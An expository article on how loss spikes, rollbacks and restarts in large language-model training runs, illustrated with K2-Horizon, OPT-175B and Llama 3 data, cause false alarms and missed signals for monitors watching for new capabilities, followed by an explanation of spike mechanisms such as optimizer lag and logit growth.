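# Loss spikes and training instabilities as a source of error in reading training runs for new AI capabilities

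## What a monitor reads in a training run, and the two ways it can be wrong

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers its predictions depend on, in many small steps. At each step, the model reads a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch. The unit is the nat, and a lower loss is better. A loss of 0.88 nats means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 41%, as a geometric average, so very bad guesses weigh heavily.

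The program uses the loss to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The optimizer, usually Adam or its variant AdamW, then uses the gradient to update the weights. The learning rate scales the update, and the gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient. Adam and AdamW also keep running averages of past gradients and their squares, so each step depends partly on earlier ones. A checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume, therefore includes the optimizer's state as well as the weights.

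The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models released the logs of a large run of this kind with its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest of its models has 375 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are used to process each token. Each batch held 33.6 million tokens, and pre-training, the main phase of training, took 450,000 steps, or about 15 trillion tokens. The learning rate rose to 0.00014 over the first 4,500 steps and then stayed there, apart from a second, shorter climb when the team changed the data. The team also clipped the gradient, scaling it down whenever its norm exceeded 1.0, and saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps.

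In such a run the loss normally falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly. The curve is surprisingly regular. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's loss by its final value and found that the curves of small and large models lay almost on top of one another. This holds if the models share a learning-rate schedule, a ratio of training tokens to weights, and a setting that controls how far back the optimizer's averaging reaches. Four of the *K2-Horizon* models, trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, also followed nearly the same normalized curve. Late in training the curve is nearly flat. Over the last 190,000 steps of the 375-billion model's pre-training, its loss went from 1.01 to 0.98.

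Loss spikes and divergences interrupt this smooth line. A loss spike is an abrupt rise that usually recovers, and a divergence is a rise from which the run does not recover without help. Two spikes from the 375-billion model show how much they vary in severity. In one, the loss rose to 1.07 for a single step, against a usual 0.89, and training continued unaffected. In the other, which began at step 84,114, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still too high at step 84,547, where that stretch of training ends. The run resumed from step 82,001, and this time the loss did not spike over the same steps.

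Resuming from the latest checkpoint is a restart, and going back to an earlier one, as here, is a rollback. Either way, the log ends up with both an accepted trajectory, made up of the steps that led to the final model, and an erased branch, made up of the steps that were thrown away. Teams differ in how readily they go back. *K2-Horizon* gives resuming from the latest checkpoint as the standard response to a spike, whereas its predecessor, *K2-V2* (2025), reports rolling back only for wide, "malignant" spikes. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, makes the same distinction between narrow spikes, which recover by themselves, and wide ones, which need intervention. Bergsma and colleagues point out that deciding whether a run has really recovered is still a matter of human judgment.

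### Why anyone would watch a run for new abilities

In-run monitoring here means watching a training run for signs that the model is acquiring a new ability, ideally before it has fully acquired it. The aim is to detect a capability transition, which is an abrupt gain in a specific ability over a short stretch of training. Engineers also watch the loss for a different purpose, to keep the run healthy.

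The case for watching comes from the abruptness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks and its use for safety, observe that a model's average performance improves smoothly while single abilities can change sharply. If an ability can appear after a little more training, they argue, then testing intermediate checkpoints "offers limited assurance about the final model". A developer who tests at step 100,000 and finds nothing dangerous has learned about step 100,000. (Some reported jumps are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, as the review grants, but sharp changes also turn up in continuous measures.)

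A test can give little warning that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of small open models, for the ability to continue a random sequence that had already occurred once in the text. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, the repetition improved the models' predictions by only 0.022 nats. At the next public checkpoint, the improvement was 9.7 nats. Nobody would have expected this jump from the earlier test results. Copying a sequence is harmless, and nobody has shown that dangerous abilities arrive in the same way. The example shows only that an ability can go from absent to fully present between two neighbouring checkpoints.

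Developers' own safety plans rely on the opposite assumption, that capabilities improve steadily. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a plan for "early warning evaluations", repeated often enough to preserve a "safety buffer" before the model reaches a critical level of capability. The plan allows for more frequent tests if progress speeds up. The assessment criticizes the plan for not explaining what the buffer is or what determines how often the tests take place. Such a buffer protects against steady progress but not against a jump between two tests. The training log is attractive because it has an entry for every step between them.

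### Four outcomes, and how to count them

A monitor is a person or program that reads each new entry in the log and can raise an alarm. Four things can happen.

| | A capability transition comes | No transition comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm, or only a late one** | Missed signal | Correct silence |

Statisticians call the two errors type I (a false alarm) and type II (a missed signal). Filling in the table requires deciding what counts as a transition and when an alarm is too late. Howe gives usable rules for both. The transition is the first moment at which the model's behaviour passes a fixed threshold. The monitor has only the log up to the present and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the transition. An alarm after the transition gets no credit, and a run with a transition but no alarm counts as a miss.

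False alarms are harder to count because this requires runs in which the ability is certain never to appear. A run that stopped early doesn't qualify, since more training might have produced the transition its alarm predicted. Howe therefore built blocked runs, in which the ability cannot form, for instance because the training text contains no repetition from which the model could learn copying.

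Any account of a monitor's errors should report lead time separately. In Howe's experiments with small models, an alarm based on training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked 30 runs almost perfectly by when the ability would arrive, but its median lead time was 50 steps. On a run with the checkpoint schedule of *K2-Horizon*, that is a fifth of the interval between checkpoints, so even a correct alarm would leave little time to act.

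Whether a false-alarm rate is measured per step or per run also matters, because the two can differ greatly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which concerns programs that check a model's output while the model is writing it, defines the false-alarm risk as the chance that an alarm sounds at any point in a harmless sequence. Applied to training, this is a rate per run. A monitor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm at each step produces four or five false alarms on average over 450,000 steps, and if the steps are independent, about 99% of runs of that length will contain at least one.

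The person who receives an alarm cares about a third quantity, precision, which is the share of alarms that correspond to a real transition. Precision depends on how rare transitions are. Cut the 450,000 steps of the *K2-Horizon* run into 1,800 stretches of 250 steps, and suppose that five of them contain a transition worth knowing about. Let the monitor catch four of the five and wrongly flag 5% of the other stretches. Five percent of 1,795 is about 90, so there are 94 alarms, of which four are true: a precision of 4%. In general,

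precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of stretches with a transition (the base rate), d the share of transitions that the monitor catches, and f the share of uneventful stretches that it flags. A perfect catch, five out of five, lifts the precision in the example only to 5%. Cutting f to 0.5% lifts it to 31%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works this out for programs that look for break-ins in computer logs. If 20 records in a million are suspicious, a detector that catches all of them needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it catches only 70% of them at the same false-alarm rate, the share of true alarms falls only to 58%. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who gets mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm. *Reasoning-Enhanced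 Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) explains that overall accuracy is no guide here, because a detector that always predicts the common outcome scores very well. In the example above, a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.7% of the stretches correctly.

The effect also appears in measurements of AI monitors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of attacks on AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks on its own. Given an attacked and an unattacked record, one detector ranked the attacked one as more suspicious 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of the records, it still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records and 39% of the difficult ones, called "hard negatives", which correspond to the disturbances in a training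 run.

### A spike goes up, a new ability goes down

Spikes seem easy for a monitor to distinguish from new abilities, because a spike raises the loss, whereas a new ability lowers it by making some of the text easier to predict. Even the well-known early-training "bump" reported in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) is a stretch of steeper decline. A monitor that flags anything unusual will raise a false alarm at every spike, but it can be set to ignore rises and look for unexpected falls.

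Disturbances also make the loss fall, because it drops quickly back to normal after a spike. In the mild single-step spike described above, the loss dropped by about 0.18 nats as it recovered, six times the entire improvement over the last 190,000 steps of pre-training. A rule sensitive enough to detect real learning late in the run will also flag a recovery like this, unless it takes into account that the loss had just risen.

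Restarts and rollbacks can also make the log misleading. After the wide spike at step 84,114, a program reading the log in chronological order would have read a loss well above normal, then a sudden return to about 0.9, with the step counter about 2,500 steps lower. The loss fell because the run had reloaded an old checkpoint. The rollback discarded whatever the model had learned since that checkpoint, so even a correct alarm on the discarded branch could refer to a transition that is not part of the final model's history. Published loss curves tend to hide this problem. The *K2-V2* team, for example, reconstructed a clean run by joining the checkpoints that led to the final model, which someone watching in real time can't do because they don't yet know which branches will survive.

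Some changes move the whole baseline, the level against which a monitor judges what is unusual. When the *K2-Horizon* team switched its largest model to a new mixture of data partway through pre-training, the loss rose from an average of 0.88 to 1.10. (The team discarded the optimizer's state at the same point, which may account for some of the rise.) The loss then fell to 1.01 over the next 50,000 steps, much faster than it had been falling before the switch. Later, between two stages of mid-training (a shorter phase on more carefully chosen data), the loss fell from 0.65 to 0.51 as the team lengthened the texts that the model reads at once. The team warns against comparing these two numbers because they come from different material, though the drop looks like a huge gain.

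A drop in training loss can mislead even when there is no visible disturbance near it. In the longest-trained group of models that Bergsma and colleagues studied, the larger models' training loss dropped below the expected curve late in the run. Their loss on held-out text, which they had not seen in training, still matched the projections, so the extra improvement was confined to the training data.

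All of these can cause false alarms, whereas added variance causes missed signals. A monitor has to judge each fall against the usual scatter of the loss, and spikes inflate any ordinary estimate of that scatter. Spikes also distort averages. A single step at a loss of 5.4, where the norm is 0.9, raises a 200-step average by more than 0.02 nats. *K2-Horizon* measures its spikes against a running median, partly because a few extreme values hardly move a median. But a median does not remove the ordinary noise from batch to batch, and a new ability that improves predictions on only a small share of the tokens may lower the total loss by less than that noise.

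## How often large training runs are disturbed

Large training runs stop and resume many times, for two unrelated reasons. Thousands of processors have to finish each step together, so one faulty machine can stop the whole run. The loss can also become unstable while the machines are working properly. These interruptions can look alike in the log because the step counter jumps back to a checkpoint in both cases.

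### From PaLM to Llama 3

Google's PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion weights, is an early and often-cited example. Later papers usually put its number of loss spikes at roughly 20. After each spike, the team restarted from about 100 steps earlier and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), an unofficial record of a workshop, summarizes a talk by Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led the training. The spikes seemed to occur with particular batches, so the team skipped them. Training took about two months, so 20 spikes would average one every three days. Because of the skipped batches, the model read different text after each restart, so researchers cannot compare the original and restarted branches step by step.

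The training of Meta's OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, is much better documented. It ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, and Meta later released the engineers' 114-page logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures on the 992 GPUs (the processors that do the training) caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. Each time, the team paused the run, searched for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. The team also replaced more than 100 hosts, the servers that hold the GPUs, and estimated from the difference between the two numbers that there were another 70 or more automatic restarts. That estimate assumes about one replaced host per restart. If it is right, hardware interrupted the run about every 14 hours.

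*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes terse entries from the logbook, including "Node failure at ~1950 steps" and "Node down - requeue for 12.52a", where 12.52a is the team's label for one segment of the run. According to another entry, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, which is a strong reason to resume the run before investigating.

The loss of OPT-175B also diverged repeatedly, though Zhang and colleagues give no count. They usually restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. In one stretch of the run, the team changed the maximum learning rate six times, once upwards, and ended at a third of the starting value. The team also tried a simpler optimizer, but switched back when progress stalled. The learning rate changes clearly affected the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on held-out text, so a person watching for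 sudden improvements would have needed the engineers' notes as well as the loss curve.

Susan Zhang, one of the project's leaders, also spoke at the workshop. According to Teague, the team had calculated that it needed about 33 days of continuous training. The run took 63 calendar days, so the machines spent only about half that time on useful training. In the month before the run, the team made about ten false starts, some of them ruined by a bug in the code. The team also trained a model with 66 billion weights, which needed several restarts and was even less stable than the larger one.

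The talk notes on sam.onl (2026) briefly describe three other well-known runs. They report frequent loss spikes for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months, and "increasingly frequent" ones for GLM-130B, some of which recovered without help. They give no number of spikes for either run. For the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, they report 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every three hours. Automation handled 99% of them.

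The Llama 3 hardware failed less than a third as often per GPU as the OPT-175B hardware, but the Llama 3 run used sixteen times as many GPUs, so it stopped more than four times as often. These are system failures, and the figure of 419 does not measure how often the loss spiked. A program that monitors such a run must handle several interruptions a day that are unrelated to learning.

### How the K2 team counts a spike

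Describing spikes as "frequent" is of little use for estimating false alarms. Counting them requires a rule for what qualifies as a spike and where one ends and the next begins. *K2-V2* introduced such a rule for its own run, and *K2-Horizon* applied it to the pre-training of all six of its models.

1. At step t, take the losses in a trailing window that covers the last 1% of the run's planned length. For a run of 1.1 million steps, this is 11,000 steps.
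2. Compute the median of those losses, m(t). This is the baseline.
3. For every step s in the window, compute the distance between its loss and the baseline at that same step, |y(s) − m(s)|. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, MAD(t), a measure of the usual scatter.
4. Express the current loss y(t) as a distance above the baseline in units of that scatter:

z(t) = (y(t) − m(t)) / (1.4826 × MAD(t)).

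5. If z(t) is greater than 5, a spike episode begins. It ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row. Any later excursion is a new episode.

The factor 1.4826 makes the scatter comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. Step 3 compares each loss with the baseline at the same point in training because the loss falls throughout the run. If the rule compared earlier losses with the current baseline, it would count the ordinary decline as scatter and miss small spikes.

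The mild single-step spike described earlier, from 0.89 to 1.07 nats, reached a z of about 15. One unit of usual fluctuation was therefore about 0.012 nats, so any loss above roughly 0.95 at that point, a z of 5, would have counted as a spike. Normally distributed noise would exceed a z of 5 about once in 3.5 million steps, so a run of 450,000 steps would most likely contain no such event. Real training noise has heavier tails, but the counts below are far too high to be ordinary scatter.

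The rule counts only abrupt rises in the loss, so the K2 figures give no base rate for equally abrupt, unexplained falls, which are what a monitor for new abilities would look for. The team also scored the spikes on abandoned branches against the baseline and scatter of the accepted trajectory, which makes all the counts comparable but can't be done while the run is still going on.

### The K2-Horizon counts

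*K2-Horizon* reports the following for pre-training. The first number in each model's name is its total weights in billions. If the model uses fewer weights for each token, an A marks that smaller number. For the largest model, phase 1 is the part of pre-training before the data changed, and phase 2 is the part after.

| Run | Steps | Episodes, accepted trajectory | Episodes, erased branches | Share of all episodes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
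|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B-A4B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B-A23B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

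The accepted trajectories contain 977 episodes and the erased branches 339. Per 100,000 steps of accepted training, the 36B model had about 3 episodes, the 32B model 9, the 7B model 37, and the largest model 40 in its first phase and 30 in its second. Size alone is a poor guide to the rate, since the 7B model spiked four times as often as the 32B model. The training text alone doesn't explain that difference either, because the two models read the same batches at every step. The same is true of the 3.7B and 36B models, which had 225 and 30 episodes respectively.

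Spikes and rollbacks are also quite different measures of trouble. The 3.7B model had 225 spikes but only one rollback, of 453 steps. The team counts four runs as stable, those of the 0.9B, 3.7B, 32B and 36B models, because none needed more than 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. The 7B model needed 3.9, and the largest needed 13.8 in its first phase and 4.6 in its second. Of the largest model's 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike episode.

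The 7B model's largest rollback discarded 22,124 steps, or about 440 billion tokens of training, which is more than the 300 billion tokens Meta planned for OPT-175B's entire learning-rate schedule. If a capability transition had happened in that stretch, the model would have had to go through it again, perhaps at a different step.

The accepted trajectory of the 375-billion model contains 154 spike episodes in 450,000 steps, about one every 2,900. Suppose again that five real transitions occur in the run. If a monitor that raises an alarm at anything unusual caught all five and also sounded once for each episode, its precision would be about 3%. Including the episodes on erased branches, which a live monitor would also encounter, brings the false alarms to 376 and lowers the precision to 1.3%. This is a worst case, since a monitor can ignore the rises in loss, though not the recoveries that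 follow them.

### Narrow spikes and wide ones

Most of the spikes on the accepted trajectory were short. In phase 1 of the largest model, half of the episodes lasted four steps or fewer, but they were often high. The median episode peaked at a z of about 17, and the largest at about 950. Smaller irregularities were much more common. The gradient norm exceeded the clipping threshold on about 1.5% of the steps executed in phase 1 (more than 3,000 steps) and on 0.5% in phase 2.

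The *K2-V2* team let narrow spikes pass but rolled back the run after wide ones, in which the loss stays high step after step, because it had seen wide spikes sometimes harm the model's later performance on tests. A rollback required the loss to stay above one limit for a whole window of steps and to exceed a higher limit at least once in that window. One severe spike near step 464,000 met both conditions, and the system restarted the run automatically.

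Spike width also matters for monitoring during a run. A narrow spike disturbs a handful of log entries, which a filter can remove without discarding much data. A wide spike can last for hundreds of steps, about as long as the interval between two checkpoints in these runs. If the run continues, the loss then falls steeply over a long period from an abnormal level.

However, the published distribution of spike widths makes spikes look milder than they were, because it covers only the accepted trajectory. It omits the wide spike at step 84,114, where the loss rose to 5.4, because the team had discarded that branch. A reader who studies only the steps that remain after rollbacks will underestimate how long the disturbances lasted.

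### What the erased branches contain

Erased branches account for 69% of the largest model's spike episodes in phase 1 and 35% in phase 2, but only 0.4% of the 3.7B model's. A cleaned-up curve therefore tends to leave out more when the run is less stable.

The 184 erased episodes of phase 1 include repeats, because the count goes up by one each time a run resumes from a checkpoint and spikes again at the same place. *K2-Horizon* describes a stretch near the end of phase 1 in which this happened repeatedly. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again almost immediately. Over ten such resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of these spiked there or within the next four steps.

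The team then rolled back further, to step 196,000. The new branch passed that point without a spike, and so did four later resumes from step 199,500. But spikes returned near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The team resumed the run from step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past step 200,520 only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The final curve shows about 1,000 steps of ordinary training here, but the live log contained more than fifty attempts, most of them short, repeating the same few steps at losses between 0.9 and 18. A monitor that treated the log as one continuous series would have found dozens of sudden, false improvements in this stretch alone, one after each failed attempt.

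The repetition also affects how to calculate false-alarm rates. The number of spikes divided by the number of steps can be treated as a constant risk only if spikes are independent. In this run they were clustered, with dozens of alarms in one stretch while most others of the same length were quiet. The average rate per step is therefore too high for most stretches and too low for that one. An analyst planning how many alarms a person will have to examine would do better to count all alarms from replays of the same steps as one incident.

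Restarts are harder to count than rollbacks. The table includes only cases in which the run went back by more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints. The forty resumes from step 200,500 don't count as rollbacks because each went back only a short way. The same distinction applies whether a hardware fault or a spike caused the restart. The figures for OPT-175B and Llama 3 instead count interruptions by cause, so restart totals can't be used to rank the three runs.

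*K2-Horizon* reports both interruptions and loss spikes for mid-training. Over 57,000 steps, the largest model had 30 restarts and 3 rollbacks, or one interruption about every 1,700 steps. The accepted trajectory shows 12 spike episodes over the same period. Ten of them barely crossed the threshold, with a peak z between 5.0 and 5.8, and the other two peaked between 10 and 20. The last stage had seven restarts and no spikes on the accepted trajectory. The learning rate was lower for most of mid-training and the loss was much calmer, but the job still stopped regularly.

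### When in a run the spikes come

The *K2-V2* run trained a dense model of 70 billion weights (a model that uses all its weights for every token). The vast majority of its spikes, including those on erased branches, fell in the first 40% of 1.25 million steps, and they were especially frequent in the first 20%. This gives some reason to hope that spikes occur only early in training, in which case a monitor could wait until they stopped.

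The newer runs do not follow that pattern. The accepted trajectories of the *K2-Horizon* models had 977 episodes, with 49.7% in the first 40% of training. An even spread would put 40% there, so the early part of training was only slightly worse than the rest. The 32B model, whose design is closest to K2-V2's, had 52% of its episodes in the first 40%, counted the same way as for K2-V2.

The team hypothesizes that the learning rate is responsible. K2-V2 used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the run. All but one of the K2-Horizon models kept the rate at its maximum until the end of pre-training. The exception, the 0.9B model, also used a cosine schedule, and 91% of its spikes came early. This fits the hypothesis, but the 0.9B model is also the smallest and was trained on less text than the others, and the team did not train any of the models twice with only the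 schedule changed.

The late spikes make monitoring harder. By then the loss hardly falls from one day to the next, so a small unexplained drop would be easy to notice if the rest of the curve were stable. A monitor can't count on a stable second half in a run with a constant learning rate. A schedule that steadies the loss also changes the slope of the curve, so the baseline has to account for the schedule.

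### Runs without spikes

Some developers report almost no disturbances. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes in training its V3 model (2024). Moonshot AI reported no loss spikes at all over the 15.5 trillion tokens used to train Kimi K2 (2025), which is unrelated to the K2 Team. A more recent example is Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialized sub-networks. It uses 13 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. According to a talk description in AI Council's *Model Systems*, its builders trained it on 17 trillion tokens with no loss spikes.

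These reports are good evidence that a very large run can avoid the kind of trouble seen in the 375B K2-Horizon model. They are weaker evidence about the number of spikes. DeepSeek ruled out only "irrecoverable" spikes, so its run could have had any number that recovered. The 3.7B K2-Horizon model had 225 episodes and only one rollback, which suggests that a run without rollbacks can contain hundreds of spikes. A count of "zero loss spikes" also depends on how spikes are detected. An engineer looking for jumps on a plot of the whole run may see none where the K2 detector, with its threshold of perhaps 0.06 nats, finds several dozen.

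A run can also be disturbed while its loss stays smooth. According to the AI Council description, Trinity Large's routing started to collapse partway through training, and the team made six changes at once in response. The team also had to recover from faults in newly released GPUs. An observer who saw only the loss, which had no spikes, might have had little reason to suspect that the training setup had just changed.

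Better methods have not eliminated the problem. Training DeepSeek-V4 (2026) was unstable and required its own remedy, even though its predecessor had become a standard example of a stable run. A team that has had one stable run therefore can't assume that the next, larger one will be stable too.

It is hard to judge how typical these runs are, because few developers publish their logs. OPT-175B was apparently the first large language model whose team released a record of its experiments, according to Teague, and most later reports include only a sentence or a smoothed curve. Developers also have more reason to publicize a clean run than to count the failures in a messy one. The available figures are hard to compare because Google's count for PaLM, Meta's count of hardware failures and the K2 Team's z-score measure different things. Most published curves also leave out the erased branches,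 which held more than half of the spike episodes in the largest K2-Horizon run.

The K2 Team has released the logs of 58 training runs along with its models. Other researchers can use the logs to recount the spikes with a different threshold, merge repeated spikes into single incidents, or reverse the detector to count sudden falls.

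## What makes the loss spike

The optimizer computes every update to lower the loss, so a spike means something went wrong between the gradient and the next prediction. Some researchers attribute spikes to the size of the update, and others to numbers inside the model that grow until its predictions or arithmetic break down.

The known causes of loss spikes in language models mostly don't involve a model reorganizing itself around a new skill. If that did happen, the model's predictions might get worse before they got better, and the spike would be a sign of learning. Something like this may happen in small models that generalize long after fitting their training data.

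### Steps too large for the curvature

The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights, and curvature measures how quickly that slope changes as the weights move. In a valley with constant curvature λ, a gradient step with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks if ηλ is between 0 and 2. If ηλ is above 2, the factor is below −1, so each step moves the weights to the opposite side of the valley and farther from the bottom.

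Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes what may be the smallest model that spikes in this way and then recovers. It has two weights and the loss

L = (w1 × w2 − 1)² / 2.

The loss is zero wherever the product of the weights is 1, so the minima form a curved valley. The curvature across the valley is w1² + w2², which is large where one weight is much bigger than the other and smallest at w1 = w2 = 1.

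Start at (3, 0.3) with a step size of 0.25. The curvature is 9.09, and 0.25 × 9.09 is 2.27, which is above 2.

1. The product is 0.9, so the error (the product minus 1) is −0.10.
2. The gradient is error × w2 = −0.03 for w1 and error × w1 = −0.30 for w2.
3. Subtracting 0.25 times the gradient gives w1 = 3.0075 and w2 = 0.375. The product is now 1.13 and the error +0.13.
4. The next update overshoots in the other direction. The product falls to 0.84 and the error is −0.16.

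The error keeps growing and reaches 0.89 after twelve updates, when the loss is about 80 times its starting value. By then w1 has fallen to 2.7 and the curvature has dropped below 8, the limit for this step size (2 divided by 0.25). The overshooting stops, and after twenty updates the error is down to 0.06. The weights settle where the curvature is about 6.7.

Every point on the valley floor gives the same output, a product of 1. The spike moved the weights to a flatter part of the valley but gave the model no new ability. The spike reflects the step size and the curvature, and a lower learning rate would have prevented it.

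High curvature alone is not enough to predict a spike, because real networks can keep training with curvature above the limit. Farid trained a very small transformer on synthetic sequences three times at each of 56 step sizes. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the largest curvature at the end was typically 7% above the limit, and training still worked. The weights oscillated in the steepest directions, but in a network a growing oscillation also tends to reduce the curvature that drives it. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

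### Adam's outdated averages

For each weight, write m for Adam's running average of the gradient g, and v for its running average of the squared gradient. At each step:

v ← β2 × v + (1 − β2) × g²

update = η × m / (√v + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, and β2 determines how slowly v changes. If the gradients suddenly grow, v lags behind and the update is too large.

Suppose a weight's gradient has stayed at size 1 long enough for v to be 1, and then jumps to 10. This example ignores momentum by using g in place of m. With β2 = 0.999, v rises only to 1.099, and the first update is 10/√1.099, or about 9.5 times the normal size. With β2 = 0.95, v rises to 5.95, and the first update is about 4 times the normal size. If the gradient stays at 10, the update remains more than twice its normal size for 277 steps with β2 = 0.999 and for 5 steps with β2 = 0.95.

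Momentum softens the jump because m also takes time to grow. If β1, the decay rate for m, has its common value of 0.9 and the gradient keeps its sign, the update peaks at about 5 times its normal size for β2 = 0.999 and only 1.1 times for β2 = 0.95.

In *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues looked for this lag in models that match images with captions, the largest of which had about a billion weights. For each layer, they computed the square root of the average of g²/v. This value is close to 1 when v is up to date and much larger when it is not. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came 1 to 8 steps after a jump in this value in the layer that first processes the image. By chance, a spike would follow such a jump only 1% of the time. The value in other layers had no such relationship with the spikes.

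A jump came before 28 of the 30 spikes, but that doesn't show what share of jumps led to a spike. An engineer would need to know that share before acting on a jump.

Spikes became more common with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. Lowering β2 eliminated them, but setting it too low slowed learning. The team preferred update clipping, which divides a layer's learning rate by the ratio whenever the ratio exceeds 1. On the largest model, update clipping and ordinary gradient clipping both removed the instability, but update clipping gave better accuracy.

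*COPUS* attributes the spikes at its batch-size changes to the same lag. The learning rate rises with the batch size, but v still reflects the gradients of the smaller batches, so the update is too large for the curvature for a few steps. Engineers know in advance when to expect these spikes.

This mechanism is plausibly linked to learning because it starts with a change in the gradients. A layer whose gradients had become small suddenly receives large ones, perhaps because the model is reorganizing itself. But an odd batch or a new batch size has the same effect on the ratio, so the spike alone is not evidence of a new ability.

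The lag also can't easily explain all the spikes in large runs. All six *K2-Horizon* models used β2 = 0.95, which nearly eliminates the jump in the example, but the 7B model still had hundreds of spikes.

### When early layers stop changing

Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, propose a different failure of Adam, in which ε is the main factor. They worked at Meta with models of 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion weights and an ε of 0.00000001. In their account, a spike develops as follows.

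1. In a very large model, the gradients of some early layers shrink below ε once those layers have learned useful features.
2. The constant ε then dominates the denominator of the update, and the layer almost stops changing.
3. Because its weights stand still and the large batches differ little from one another, the layer gets nearly the same gradient at every step. For each of its weights, m/√v settles near +0.92 or −0.92.
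4. The rest of the model keeps changing. Eventually a batch comes along for which the layer's old features are a poor fit, and the layer's gradient rises above ε.
5. Nearly all the layer's weights now take a full-sized step at once. Such a step depends on the signs of the gradients but not on their sizes, and with billions of weights it points almost at a right angle to the direction that would lower the loss. The next gradient is larger still, which starts a chain reaction.
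6. The gradients begin to vary widely from step to step, the pattern breaks up, and the loss usually recovers.

The observations fit this theory. In two spikes of the 546-billion-parameter model, the gradients of the early layers grew one step before the loss did. The 7- and 30-billion models had no spikes and no layers with the two-sided pattern of step 3, and the 65-billion model was moderately unstable. But Molybog and colleagues did not train a comparable model with a different optimizer, which they say would be needed to confirm that Adam is the cause. The theory also does not explain why the loss sometimes fails to come back down.

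If the theory is right, a spike carries a little information about learning, namely that some early layers had already settled. That is not evidence of a new ability, and the batch that sets off the chain reaction only needs to be unusual.

### Attention scores and output scores that grow too large

A transformer converts scores, known as logits, into proportions in two places. Each attention layer compares a query vector for the current token with key vectors for the earlier tokens to determine how much weight each earlier token gets. The output layer scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. In both places, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, Z. A logit that is 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one that is 10 higher gets about 22,000 times the weight.

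When attention logits grow very large, a layer gives almost all its attention to a single earlier token. A small change in the model's weights can then abruptly switch that attention to another token. QK-norm, the standard remedy, normalizes the query and key vectors before the model compares them, so the logits can't grow just because the vectors get longer.

Output logits can also drift together. Adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so the ordinary loss does not keep them near zero. Google's PaLM team introduced z-loss to address this. It adds the penalty λ × (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits and λ is usually 0.0001. The penalty is 0.01 nats when log Z is 10 and 1 nat when log Z is 100, which is about as much as the whole loss of the largest K2-Horizon model at the end of pre-training.

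*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram et al., 2026) analyzes a short spike in a model with 162 million weights. The model's worst prediction during the spike came in the middle of the word "Commandery". After "Command", the model gave the fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss on the correct ending, "ery", was 610 nats. Replacing "Command" with a comma reduced the loss on the same ending to 12.7 nats.

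A small number of predictions like this one accounted for most of each short spike. Leaving the worst 0.2% of tokens out of training removed the visible spikes, but the model also learned less well. In a batch of 262,144 tokens, 0.2% is about 520 tokens. At 100 nats each, they would raise the average loss by 0.2 nats even if no other prediction changed. A spike in the average can therefore look like a general setback when almost all the model's predictions are normal.

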